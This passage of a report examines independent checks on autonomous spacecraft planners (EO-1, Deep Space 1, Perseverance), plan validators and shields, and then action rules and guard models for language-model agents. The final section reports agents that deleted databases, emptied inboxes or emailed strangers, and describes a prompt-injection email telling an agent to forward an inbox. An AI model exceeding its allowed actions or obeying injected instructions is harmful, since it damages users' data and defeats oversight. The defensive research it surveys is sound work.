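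Suppose a modeller lists a recording as creating two files when it creates four. With 60 files already stored, CASPER predicts 62. The executive's check, generated from the same entry, also calculates 62 and lets the recording start. The recorder then needs room for 64 files and doesn't have it. A more recent count of stored files doesn't help, because the mistake is in the number the check adds to it.

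Generated checks had one practical advantage, since the planner and the executive could not have different versions of a rule. Two models written by hand can easily differ, and then the executive blocks plans that are legal in CASPER's model. The team gave up some independence for this consistency, which is reasonable for an executive that mainly responds to changed conditions, as long as nobody treats the generated checks as evidence that the rules are right.

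### The Hyperion calibration listing

The generated check for Hyperion's calibration is the one whose comments and code contradict each other about the instrument's cover. The paper gives the cover's position in five places:

| Where the requirement appears | Position of the cover |
|---|---|
| The paper's explanation of the example | Open |
| Comment in CASPER's definition of the activity | Open |
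| Constraint in CASPER's definition | Closed |
| Comment in the executive's script | Open |
| Check in the executive's script | Closed |

The mismatch may be a misprint or a slip in simplifying the example for publication. The comments, rather than the constraint, could also be wrong, since EO-1 performed dark calibrations, which presumably need a closed cover. Or the constraint in the model could have been a real mistake. Cichy and colleagues don't mention any related problem in flight, and the listing shouldn't be taken as evidence of one. The version Fox and colleagues reprinted in 2005 has the same mismatch.

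Suppose, though, that the listing is wrong and the cover should have been open. CASPER would have scheduled the calibration with the cover closed, and its plan would have satisfied its model. Just before sending the commands, the executive would have confirmed that the cover was closed. The workstation simulator compared activities with CASPER's model, so it would have reported no violation. Fault protection would not have acted, because a closed cover poses no danger. All these safeguards would have missed the error because they shared a source or checked for something else.

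A comparison with the operators' past command sequences could have exposed the mistake, since those sequences would have opened the cover first. Anyone who looked at the resulting data and expected to see light could also have caught it.

### A monitor with no knowledge of the models

The team's most independent automatic check was the safety monitor it used in testing, because the monitor's developers knew nothing of either model. The monitor read the spacecraft commands that the autonomy software issued and fed them into state machines, one or more for each safety or operating constraint. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few states and changes state when it receives certain inputs.

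For Hyperion's time limit, such a machine could work as follows:

1. It starts in the state "off".
2. A switch-on command moves it to "on" and starts a timer.
3. A switch-off command moves it back to "off".
4. If the timer reaches 19 minutes while the state is "on", the machine reports a violation.

This design covers much more than a check of the plan does. For example, CASPER's plan might correctly include a switch-off activity that the executive's script fails to turn into a command. A plan checker would find nothing wrong, but the monitor would report a violation because it never received the switch-off command. Engineers treated every violation the monitor found as a high-priority defect.

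The monitor still took its constraints from the same safety and model reviews as everything else, so it had no state machine for any hazard the reviewers overlooked.

Writing the constraints out a second time was still worthwhile. Suppose one engineer thinks the rule about covers and manoeuvres includes small pointing corrections, while another thinks it applies only to large turns. Their programs will give different results for some command sequence, and somebody will have to ask the operators which reading is right. If the check were generated from the first engineer's constraints, both programs would contain that engineer's reading, and nobody would ask the operators about it.

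The next table compares the monitor with the other two kinds of check for some typical faults.

| Fault | Generated check in the executive | Safety monitor | Fault protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spacecraft's state changes after planning | Catches it if the telemetry is current | Misses it unless the change shows in the commands | Catches it if it crosses a monitored limit |
| A modeller enters too long a time limit for an instrument | Misses it if generated from that entry | Catches it if a test exceeds the true limit | Catches it in flight |
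| A script leaves out a switch-off command | Misses it if it checks only conditions for starting | Catches it | Catches it in flight |
| The reviews overlook a hazard | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if an existing limit happens to cover it |

Cichy and colleagues don't report how many violations the monitor found, or how many of those the simulator had missed. Those numbers would have been the best available measure of how much the monitor's independence helped.

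### Plan validators

The Remote Agent's plan checker was built for one mission. Researchers have since developed general ones, called plan validators, which check whether a proposed plan solves a given planning problem. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes them as relatively small programs, independent of the planner. The best known is VAL, which reads plans written for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a language many planning researchers share. The organisers of the International Planning Competitions have used VAL since 2002.

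A validator can have bugs too. The release notes for VAL, King's College London's validator for the planning language PDDL, mention "significant bug fixes" in one version. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) show in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* that existing validators contain errors. To avoid such errors, they wrote a mathematical definition of a valid plan for part of PDDL, built a validator, and used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that the validator follows the definition. Their validator covers only classical planning, which has no durations and so couldn't express a 19-minute limit directly. Later researchers have verified a validator for plans with durations.

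If a validator is provably correct, any plan that passes it satisfies the model, whether or not the planner is sound. Engineers could then use a fast, complicated planner with many untested search rules and reject its occasional bad plans. This nearly reverses the first argument, because proving the planner correct would be the redundant step instead of checking its plans. Passing a verified validator is better evidence that a plan obeys the model than several hundred test cases, because the validator checks the particular plan about to run.

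However, the validator checks a plan only against the planning problem it is given. If the model in that problem contains a wrong limit, even a perfect validator will enforce it.

Validators also have nothing to check when the planner produces no plan. The 2025 paper covers that case with certificates that a problem has no solution. These would help engineers tell whether the planner ran out of time or no legal plan could meet the goals.

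### A rule missing from the planner's model

A validator can check things the planner's model doesn't cover if people give it additional rules. In *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) describe a real error found this way. Their planner, MrSPOCK, helped the European Space Agency plan operations for the Mars orbiter Mars Express, dividing about three months at a time into periods for science, communication with Earth and maintenance.

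The team added a verifier based on two model checkers. For each plan, it worked roughly like this:

1. A translator turned every timeline in the planner's model into a state machine, with the permitted order and duration of its states. Science, for example, had to last between 36 and 68 minutes.
2. The translator turned the plan into further state machines that stepped through the planned values at the planned times.
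3. It added an observer, which moved to a failure state if the plan and the timelines disagreed or if two timelines broke a constraint between them.
4. The model checker searched for any way to reach the failure state. If it found one, it returned the series of events that led there.

In principle, the same method could cover plans with flexible times, like the Remote Agent's, because the model checker could explore every start time the plan allows.

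Verification showed that MrSPOCK could produce plans that broke a rule requiring maintenance every two to five orbits. MrSPOCK's designers had left the rule out of the planner's temporal model and relied on the search procedure to enforce it, but a subtle bug in that procedure's optimiser let violations through. Cesta and colleagues fixed the problem by changing some of the optimiser's settings. They believe the bug could have gone unnoticed for quite a while without the verifier.

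The plans satisfied the temporal model, so checking them against that model alone could not have found the error. The translator also built the verifier's input from that model, so the missing rule must have come from somewhere else, presumably from the properties that users write separately for the model checker. The check found the error because the rule came from an independent source. A completely different program with the same rules as the model would have passed the same bad plans.

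Verifying plans with a model checker has a practical limit, because the number of states the checker has to explore can grow exponentially. The published tests covered plans of one to ten days with up to 335 tasks, while MrSPOCK's plans cover three months.

### Searching the model for bad plans

Engineers can search a planner's model for bad plans before the planner produces one. In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues wrote a program that converts models in the language of ASPEN, CASPER's parent system, into input for the model checker SPIN. They tried it on EO-1's model. They estimate that SPIN can analyse billions of plans, compared with about 100 sample plans that people can inspect by hand.

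They explain the method with a small model of a rover that drills a hole, transmits the results and recharges its battery.

1. They ask SPIN for any plan that ends in a transmission. It returns one in which the rover transmits before it has drilled, because the modeller forgot to require that the data buffer be full.
2. They add that requirement and ask again. This time SPIN finds no plan. The rover starts with 75 units of power and gains 25 by charging, and drilling and transmitting use all 100. But the model requires at least 10 units to remain.
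3. They raise the starting power to 85 and the battery's capacity to 110. SPIN now finds a sensible plan, and a search for one that transmits without drilling finds nothing.

A plan validator would have missed both mistakes. The first produced a plan that satisfied the faulty model, so the plan would have passed. The second made the model so strict that there was no plan to validate. Overly strict constraints caused the two transceiver problems on EO-1, and checks that examine only finished plans cannot reveal such constraints.

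SPIN checks the order of events but not how long they last, so it can find a manoeuvre that starts before the covers close but can't distinguish 19 minutes from 29. For a large model, Havelund and colleagues claim only that SPIN shows "with high probability" that the model allows no unsafe plan, since the search may run out of memory before it finishes. Here too, people have to write down what makes a plan bad.

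### Shields for learned schedulers

Some newer satellite schedulers are neural networks trained by trial and error in simulation. They don't search for a plan that satisfies a list of constraints, so their choices are not correct by construction. An independent check can therefore catch unsafe choices, even if it applies rules that the designers already know. A check that replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one is called a shield.

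In *Performance Evaluation of Shielded Neural Networks for Autonomous Agile Earth Observing Satellites*, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub tested four shields on a simulated satellite. At each step, a network chose whether to charge the battery, transmit data, slow the spinning wheels that turn the satellite, or photograph one of the next 32 targets. The satellite failed if its battery ran out or a wheel spun too fast. The shields checked the current action every 60 seconds. The networks had trained on runs of three orbits, but the tests lasted 90.

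| Conditions in training | Survived without a shield | Survived with a shield | Actions the shields changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49.8% | 99.67–100% | 1.5–6% |
| Stronger outside forces on the satellite | 76.67% | 100% | Under 4% |
| Battery and wheels too generous to fail | 0% | 99.5–100% | 27–38% |

The results are impressive, especially for the third network, which had never needed to learn to charge its battery and failed after an average of 2.38 orbits without a shield. A shield kept it working but didn't make it schedule well. With many targets, it collected less than the other two networks because it charged only when the shield forced it to, sometimes while passing over a region full of targets.

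One shield was a set of hand-written rules that made the satellite charge if the battery might not last through the next period of darkness, and slow its wheels once they reached 70 percent of maximum speed. It changed far fewer actions than the other three shields, but it offered no mathematical guarantee and failed in a few unusual cases.

The designers of the other shields calculated them from a simplified model of the satellite, using simulations to estimate how likely each action was to lead to an unsafe state. Two of these shields also occasionally lost a satellite, so their guarantees evidently depend on how well the simplified model matches the full one. The tests were also simulated, so they might not reveal differences between the simulated battery and a real one. All four shields protected only the battery and the wheels, so none would have blocked an action for overheating the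 camera.

The share of actions a shield changes directly measures how often its choices differ from the scheduler's. For CASPER and a check generated from CASPER's model, that share should be zero unless conditions change or the software has a bug. But a share of zero doesn't show whether the check is unnecessary or has the same errors as the planner.

### When aircraft makers may skip the check

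Developers of certified aircraft software face a similar choice when a program generates their code from a model. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, they normally have to verify the generated code much as they would handwritten code. They may skip some of that verification only if they have qualified the generator, which means producing evidence that it works as specified. The evidence must be stronger where an error could do more harm.

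Under the standard, developers can therefore treat a second check as redundant, but only after they prove the main assumption behind that argument. Qualification addresses mistakes in translating the model into code. It doesn't show that the model is right, so developers still have to verify the model against the requirements.

By this standard, the case for exempting the Remote Agent's planner would have been weak, because its team had no objective measure of the planner's reliability.

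In the collection edited by Fox and colleagues, Marcel Becker and Douglas Smith discuss Planware, a system that generates scheduling programs from models. It could produce 100,000 lines of code in a few minutes, but it gave no explicit guarantee that the code matched the model. Becker and Smith propose that the generator should produce a proof along with each program. A certifying authority could then check the proof and wouldn't need to trust the generator, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

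A validator can test a plan directly against the constraints, so the plan needs no separate proof of this kind. The Remote Agent's checker ran quickly, although it ran on the ground rather than on the spacecraft's slow processor. Skipping that run would therefore save very little time. Most of the effort in an independent check goes into having people work out the rules a second time, without copying them from the planner's model.

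## What human review became on missions with rule-encoding planners

The last premise of the argument is that reviewers of individual commands only catch broken rules. If that is true, a mission with a rule-encoding planner could stop reviewing commands and lose nothing. Nobody has tested this premise directly. A fair test would require flying the same mission with and without review and counting the errors.

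The available evidence is which checks teams kept or dropped once they had a rule-encoding planner. It is indirect, because a team may keep a useless check out of habit or drop a useful one to save money. But the teams would have had to explain the loss of a spacecraft, so their choices suggest what they thought review was for.

### Deep Space 1: reviewing the rehearsal

In conventional operations, engineers often run a new sequence on a simulator to predict how the spacecraft will respond. They revise the sequence if they don't like the prediction, and later compare the prediction with telemetry, according to Pell, Sawyer and colleagues in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*. Reviewers can therefore examine both the commands and their expected effects before the sequence is sent to the spacecraft.

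The Remote Agent made its predictions on board. The planner stored general predictions in the plan, and the diagnosis program worked out detailed ones from each command. By then the software was ready to act, so nobody on Earth had a chance to object.

The designers first built a prototype that did as much of the operators' work as possible. In October 1995 it handled a simulated arrival at Saturn, when people can't intervene. When the designers began working with Deep Space 1's operators, they added ways for people to step in. Operators could send goals, timed low-level commands or both. They could also tell the software that a sensor was faulty or that it shouldn't use some device, and choose how much detail it reported. Pell and colleagues considered these additions critical to operating an autonomous spacecraft successfully. This counts somewhat against the premise, since the planner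 enforced the same constraints with or without these additions.

For the Remote Agent's flight in May 1999, people reviewed nearly everything except the plans the software made on board. They checked the goals, late changes to the software, records of ground runs and a full rehearsal of the final six-hour scenario. During the flight runs, they watched the telemetry, ready to switch the Remote Agent off.

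So the commands engineers reviewed were those from rehearsals. This was practical for an experiment that Pell and colleagues had expected to last a week and that ended up controlling the spacecraft for little more than a day. A mission with new goals every week would need a new rehearsal each time and someone to read the results.

### Earth Observing-1: a handover in stages

The Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) team handed over control much more gradually. Sherwood et al. and Rabideau et al. describe most of the stages, and NASA gives the dates of the later tests.

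| When | What the software did | How people limited or checked it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Ran the cloud-detection programs on the satellite | Tested them separately from the planner and executive |
| May 2003 | Sent simple commands through the executive | Watched the telemetry during ground contacts |
| July 2003 | Generated commands with CASPER on the ground | Put the commands in the day's ordinary sequence |
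| October 2003 | Planned on board, first for goals needing only a few commands | Followed planning and execution over a series of contacts |
| January 2004 | Turned the satellite, took an image, transmitted it and erased the recorder | Watched the imaging first, then let the whole sequence run out of contact |
| March to May 2004 | Chose follow-up images and which data to keep | Compared its decisions with the images |

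The July tests checked CASPER's output without giving it any control. Its commands went up in an ordinary sequence and the original flight software executed them, so people could treat them exactly like an operator's commands.

The team planned for the software to analyse each image and erase the cloudy ones. In the early tests, the engineers replaced the erase step with a dummy activity that did nothing, so the satellite still transmitted the images it judged cloudy and people could check whether the software was right. This is a good way to hand over a decision, because mistakes lose no data while people are still looking for them.

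About a week before each flight test, the autonomy team and EO-1's operators wrote a scenario and ran it several times on a flight testbed. NASA lists what they checked:

- CASPER found a plan with no conflicts.
- The goals it scheduled fitted the starting conditions and the constraints.
- The executive sent its commands on time.
- The order of the commands was safe.

The last of these is command review done on a rehearsal. After the flight, the team compared the satellite's logs with the testbed's and investigated every inconsistency.

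In one rehearsal, the testbed's main computer restarted when the software commanded a radio contact. This had never happened on the satellite. Engineers compared the commands with EO-1's normal sequence and found that they matched. They eventually reproduced the restart using only ground commands, concluded that the testbed was at fault and went ahead with the flight test, which succeeded. A rule checker would have found nothing wrong with the commands, but someone still had to decide whether it was safe to continue.

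By May 2004 the software had completed each of four kinds of task five times, and NASA declared it validated. Five successes per task type are weak evidence of reliability, but the team kept using the software. EO-1 adopted it as its primary operations system in November 2004 and ran it full time from January 2005, by which time it had planned hundreds of images.

### A single cut-off

The autonomy software could reach the rest of the satellite only through a program called the bridge, which passed commands and telemetry between it and the original flight software. Operators could disable the flow of commands through the bridge, and telemetry showed them whether the flow was on or off. They could also restart the recorder's processor, where the autonomy software ran, and return to the original code, as they did after each of the early flight tests.

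A single cut-off is easy to understand, and an operator can use it without first working out which program has gone wrong. But the operator had to be in contact with the satellite, which was possible for only a few percent of the day. The bridge therefore let people stop the software after a bad result or before a risky period, but it couldn't stop one bad command before it was sent, as a reviewer can.

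### Operations before and after

Rabideau and colleagues compare EO-1's old and new routines in 15 steps, which reduce to these:

| Work | Before | With the autonomy software |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the target list, ground station schedule and orbit predictions | Done on the ground | Unchanged |
| Set the priority of each target | People | People |
| Select targets and schedule downlinks, turns and wheel commands | People, by hand | CASPER on the ground (still a proposal at the time) |
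| Send instructions to the satellite | A command sequence | Goals |
| Work out the detailed plan | On the ground | CASPER on board |
| Respond to a new event, such as a flood | People reschedule and send a new sequence | The onboard software reschedules, with no new uplink |

Review isn't a separate step in either routine, but the description of the new ground software includes it. Scientists chose observations and analysis settings through a web page, and a program converted these into goals. The team then ran the goals on ground testbeds and passed only the validated ones to the operators. After the flight, the team also validated the telemetry and images.

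In the new routine, people reviewed goals and the results of test runs. Rabideau and colleagues don't say how closely anyone read the individual commands from those runs. People probably didn't keep reading them all for long, since avoiding that work was much of the attraction.

The new routine was more flexible. According to Chien and colleagues, before the software, people typically chose observations 6 to 12 days ahead, and late changes took so much manual work that they were limited to a few events. With the software, scientists commonly made requests two days ahead. When hardware problems disabled two ground stations that together normally handled over half of EO-1's passes, the team built new schedules within hours.

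People also kept full responsibility for maintaining EO-1's orbit and managing the momentum of its reaction wheels. NASA explains that the satellite had three wheels instead of four, which made managing them too complicated to include in CASPER's model. If engineers can't put a constraint into a planner, people still have to make sure it is respected.

As the team came to trust the software, they monitored it less. Chien and colleagues write that some of the software's developers became strongly averse to risk, while the flight operators were often more willing to push the software hard, even though they were responsible for the satellite.

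### What the saving consisted of

The sources disagree about how much money this saved:

| | Annual cost before | Annual cost after | What got the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | $3.6 million | $1.6 million | The autonomy software, for about $1 million of the $2 million reduction |
| Sherwood and colleagues | $2.5 million | $1.0 million | The software and the ground automation that followed it |

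Both sets of figures come from EO-1's mission manager, and neither source explains the difference. NASA's figures compare fiscal years 2005 and 2006. NASA's report dates from August 2005, before fiscal year 2006 began that October, so the lower figure must have been a budget or forecast.

NASA also reports a much larger saving, $113 million over five years, but only $5 million of that comes from lower operating costs. The rest is based on the assumption that the software made EO-1's images ten times as valuable.

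Some of EO-1's efficiency came from its operators, whom Chien and colleagues credit with raising output from several images a day to about 16. They also write that most of the easy opportunities for automation had been used before their software flew.

A saving of $1 million a year is still large for a mission costing a few million, so the planner replaced a good deal of labour. But the figures don't separate checking the finished commands from preparing the sequence, which includes choosing times and resolving conflicts, so they don't show how much of that labour was review.

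### Rovers with planning software on the ground

MAPGEN, which ran on Earth, enforced the flight rules in plans for Spirit and Opportunity. People still reviewed each plan at the daily meeting, largely to decide whether it was a good use of the day.

Planning on the ground is inefficient even when the plans are good, because people leave margins in case their estimates are wrong. Telemetry from the Curiosity rover showed that cautious predictions of heating times left it idle (JPL, 2025).

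Perseverance worked in a similar way for more than two years after it landed, carrying out activities at times set by operators on the ground. Its onboard planner took over on 5 October 2023. According to JPL (2024), the aim was to move resource management to the rover, which tracks its energy, heater state and stored data. Operators send a range of execution times for each activity, and the planner sets when the rover acts, sleeps and wakes.

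The rover makes a new schedule when it activates a plan or wakes up, when an activity fails or ends early or late, and when a timer runs out. Waldram says the rover can adjust to changes in temperature and battery performance. Nobody on Earth can read the final schedule in advance, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet.

Reviewers can still examine what they send, and one feature of the software makes this more important. To save computing time, the scheduler doesn't go back and move activities it has already placed, as JPL (2025) explains. The Remote Agent's planner would have backtracked. An invented example shows why this matters:

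| Activity | Length | May start |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 10:00 to 13:00 |
| B | 1 hour | 10:00 to 10:30 |

Suppose activities A and B can't overlap. If the scheduler considers A first and places it at 10:00, B no longer fits and the rover leaves it out. If it considers B first, B fits at 10:00 and A at 11:00. Both schedules satisfy the same constraints, but a scientist who needed B would object to the first. People on the ground therefore need to know the order in which the scheduler considers activities, and JPL's description of the software mentions this for specific Martian days.

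The reported gains are moderate and believable. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) puts the increase in science productivity at more than 10 percent. These gains come from time and energy that the old, cautious schedules wasted. They are a good reason to let a rover choose when to carry out its activities, but they don't show that people could safely stop reviewing those activities.

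People also review the limits themselves. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that after Perseverance met dense boulder fields and steep slopes, its team ran thousands of simulations before raising the allowed tilt to 24 degrees and reducing the clearance required under the rover to 20 centimetres. A planner that enforces a tilt limit can't determine that the limit is too cautious for the ground ahead. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* (Kuthunur) reports that the team also tested the instructions for two drives planned with a language model in December 2025 on a "digital twin" of the rover before sending them.

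### Judgements that the constraints left open

EO-1's team faced a choice like this when scheduling follow-up images. A typical request was to photograph a volcano, analyse the image on board and take another if the volcano was erupting. Sometimes the schedule had room for the first image but not the second. The team could cancel the whole request, since its purpose was to follow an eruption, or keep the first image and drop the analysis. NASA considers either option acceptable. Cancelling left gaps in the schedule that other images didn't always fill, so the team kept the first image.

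Software can apply that policy once somebody has chosen it. But the choice depends on how much a single image of a volcano is worth, which can't be determined from the satellite's hardware.

People also had to decide what to do about events they didn't understand. In November 2003, EO-1's recorder switched itself off near the end of an image. The developers and operators agreed to study the telemetry, repeat the test on the ground and check certain automatic responses. If they found nothing after three weeks, they would run the test in flight again anyway, this time photographing a ground station so they could watch the telemetry live.

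They found the cause after two and a half weeks by reading the code. The recorder's processor was fully loaded in flight, though its load had reached only 80 percent on the testbed. The full load delayed a routine memory check for more than eight seconds, which triggered an undocumented response that turned off the recorder.

In January 2005 the planner crashed during a quiet period. This time the team gave itself only two weeks before restarting it, because they already had about a year of successful operation and 800 images. Chien and colleagues report that the team couldn't reproduce the crash but eventually traced it to a new program that wrote its results into CASPER's memory.

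The shorter deadline is understandable, but a new software release introduced the fault, and most of the 800 images provided little evidence about the new code. A good record made people more willing to fly with an unexplained fault, even though part of that record no longer applied.

Onboard analysis can also prevent people from seeing unfamiliar events. According to NASA, the software returned 837 of the 97,350 megabytes acquired in its studies of volcanoes, ice and floods, less than 1 percent. Ground tests had shown that heavy smoke or cloud could make the flood-detection program fail. A scientist would recognise the smoke in such an image at once, but could see the image only if the satellite transmitted it.

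Most of these judgements didn't require anyone to read each command before it was sent. People can weigh priorities when they set goals, and they can investigate an anomaly afterwards. This is the best defence of a weaker version of the premise, in which review adds a lot but much of it can happen at other stages. Not all of it can, though. When CASPER deleted a ground contact in January 2005, the goals were fine and the plan was consistent with the model. A person reading the revised plan would have had a good chance of noticing that the contact was missing.

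### Errors that reviewers missed

A defender of the planner can reply that reviewers also let serious errors through, as they did before the loss of Mars Global Surveyor. In a preliminary report published in April 2007, NASA's review board traced the loss to a memory update that operators had sent to the orbiter in June 2006. The update went to the wrong memory address and corrupted settings for the solar panels and the main antenna.

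The errors had no obvious effect for five months. Then, on 2 November, a routine adjustment of the solar panels set off a series of alarms. The spacecraft turned to an angle that left one battery in direct sunlight. That battery overheated, and both eventually ran down. The antenna was pointing the wrong way, so the orbiter couldn't transmit data about its condition. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but the procedures were not good enough to catch the errors.

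This case shows that review can fail badly, but not that a planner would have done better, because people send memory updates on both kinds of mission. Pell and colleagues describe the traditional way to change a parameter as writing new values directly into known memory addresses. EO-1's crash in January 2005 also came from writing to the wrong address, and that mission had a planner, an executive and fault protection.

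JPL's studies of command errors on missions such as Voyager and Magellan add many more cases of errors that got through.

The reply also needs to separate two claims, that a planner without review is no worse than review without a planner, and that review adds nothing once there is a planner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 plans would be faulty without a planner or review, 80 because they break an encoded rule and 20 for other reasons. The planner prevents all 80. Reviewers catch 90 percent of the plans that break a rule but only a quarter of the others.

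| Arrangement | Broken rules that get through | Other faults that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Planner only | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Planner and review | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The planner does better than the reviewers here, even though they catch five faults it can't. The fact that reviewers make mistakes therefore supports the first claim but has no bearing on the second. Whether catching those five faults justifies the cost of review depends on how much harm one of them could do.

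### Mission by mission

EO-1 went furthest in giving up command review, but it had less to lose than most missions. Sherwood and colleagues note that the mission had already met its original goals, with over 18,000 data collections against a target of 1,000. A team flying a new spacecraft towards a single encounter would have good reason to be more cautious.

| Mission | Review of individual commands | What people reviewed instead or as well | Outcome |
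|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1, May 1999 | Covered rehearsals, but not the plans made in flight | Goals, the model, software changes and live telemetry | Moved to goals, models and rehearsals, for about a day of control |
| EO-1 flight tests, 2003 to 2004 | Covered testbed runs before each flight, with logs compared afterwards | Scenarios, models and the software's decisions about images | Kept, but on rehearsals |
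| EO-1 routine operations, from late 2004 | Gave way to operations that increasingly ran unwatched | Target priorities, goals, model changes and anomalies | Largely removed for commands, and moved to goals and models |
| Spirit and Opportunity | Continued on the ground | The whole day's plan, at a daily meeting | Kept |
| Perseverance, since October 2023 | Can't cover the exact schedule, which the rover chooses | Activities, permitted times, search order and operating limits | Moved for timing, kept for most of the rest |

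## Hard-coded action rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents raise the same question about review as onboard planners do. An agent carries out a task by calling functions, known as tools, that search an inbox, run a program or send money. If a person has to approve every call, the agent saves little work, but if nobody does, a mistake takes effect at once. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents emptied users' inboxes, deleted production databases and attacked outside infrastructure. In another case, a web-browsing agent that couldn't find what it was looking for collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

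An action policy is a fixed, machine-checked rule on what an agent may do, enforced outside the language model. It closely resembles a flight rule, so CASPER's record might seem to show that fixed rules can replace review of each action. This comparison is this report's own and seems not to have been published before. Tiffany and colleagues instead trace action policies to operating systems, where a "reference monitor" checks what each program tries to do. For spacecraft, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes guardrails that override an autonomous controller when they predict it will break a constraint.

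### A refund limit, step by step

An action policy applies at the moment when the model proposes a tool call:

1. The model names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the amount of a refund.
2. A separate program intercepts the call before it runs.
3. The program tests the arguments against the rules, often together with context such as database records or earlier calls.
4. It lets the call run, blocks it and tells the model why, or asks a person to decide.

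Suppose an online shop lets its support agent make small refunds without asking anyone. An invented policy for this could read as follows, with the program applying the first line that fits:

```
When the agent calls issue_refund(order, amount, destination):
    block  if destination is not the original payment method
    block  if amount is more than the customer paid
    ask    if amount is more than $100
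    allow  otherwise
```

A customer has paid $240 for an order with a gift card. The policy gives these results:

| Proposed refund | Result |
|---|---|
| $40 to the gift card | Allow |
| $180 to the gift card | Ask a supervisor |
| $40 to a credit card | Block |
| $300 to the gift card | Block |

This policy checks each refund separately, so the agent can make two $90 refunds on the same order, each under the $100 limit, and give the customer $180 without involving a supervisor. A third would bring the total to $270, more than the customer paid. To prevent this, the rule has to add up all the refunds on an order. Deep Space 1's modellers had the same problem with their 12-hour limit on thrusting, and solved it by keeping a running total.

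Blocking a call doesn't have to end the task. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer returns an order paid for with a gift card and wants the money on a Mastercard. The checking program blocks the agent's call to submit that return and sends the reason to the model, which explains the rule to the customer. The customer accepts a refund to the gift card, and the agent resubmits the return with that change.

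### What the rules prevented and what they cost

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule applies before a money transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member.

Researchers tested hard-coded action rules on an agent controlling a robot arm. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With them, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent, a small loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have finished. People had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the same kinds of risk, so the test shows that rules can stop hazards somebody has already described.

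Rules for an agent that writes and runs code were less exact. Given risky instructions, the agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. In two categories, the agent's programs did not contain the fault it had been asked for. The rules caught about 91 percent of the programs in the other categories. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different danger, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that includes summarising recent emails. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent's policy has rules that allow the calls the task needs, and it blocks every other call. No rule allows sending email, so the program blocks the forwarding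 and the agent goes on to finish the summary.

AgentDojo is a set of everyday office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Progent cut the share of these attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, with little effect on ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. These figures are for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks without Progent, but adding it still cut the share that succeeded from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

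Fixed rules can help an agent complete its tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a customer service agent for a simulated airline. The agent's tools carried out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the airline's policy forbade. In 78 percent of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. Adding four checks, called gates, raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-4o mini, from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain.

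Almost all of the total came from the gate on cancellations, which was correct all 161 times it blocked a call. Another gate was correct only 5 percent of the time. A team that looked only at the total would have concluded that all four gates were good.

The gates also had limits familiar from EO-1. They added little in a simulated shop where the tools already refused forbidden changes. On the airline tasks where a gate blocked an action, success rose from 13.8 percent to only 33.1 percent, because blocking a bad action doesn't ensure that the agent will find a good one.

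Some rules are too vague to test this way, so other systems use a language model as the guard. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) used GPT-4o to extract rules from policy documents and gave each rule a weight, because treating every rule as absolute would block too many harmless actions. The guard raised false alarms 4.8 percent of the time and identified 90.1 percent of the rule violations, but a spacecraft planner that broke one in ten of its encoded rules would have failed its tests.

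Guards of this kind are also slow. *NOMOS* (2026) reports that one of them lengthened airline simulations by 74 percent on average, while a fixed check takes microseconds. Training has made them more effective, though. In tests with newer models, *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that agents not given the policy made forbidden calls in over 98 percent of the cases designed to provoke such calls. A guard trained for the purpose reduced this to about 8 percent.

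### When a language model writes the rules

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules in their rule language. Its rules for the code agent caught 87.26 percent of the risky programs. Many of the misses occurred because the model, when asked to protect important configuration files, wrote a rule that covered only the files named in its examples.

For the robot arm, the reported figure is 95.56 percent, but the paper calls it the share of hazardous cases stopped in one place and "precision" in another. Precision is the share of blocked actions that really were hazardous, which is a different thing, so the figure doesn't tell us how many hazards got through. The individual mistakes are more informative:

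- Given the vague requirement not to pour liquids in ways that cause harm, the model banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.
- A rule about misplacing lighted candles didn't check whether the robot was holding a lighted candle.
- A rule for self-driving cars made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres, where the human-written rule had it slow down, follow or overtake.

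EO-1's team had to worry about the same two kinds of modelling error. The ban on pouring is too strict, which someone would notice the first time they asked for a plant to be watered. The candle rule is too loose, and that error could go unnoticed until there was a fire.

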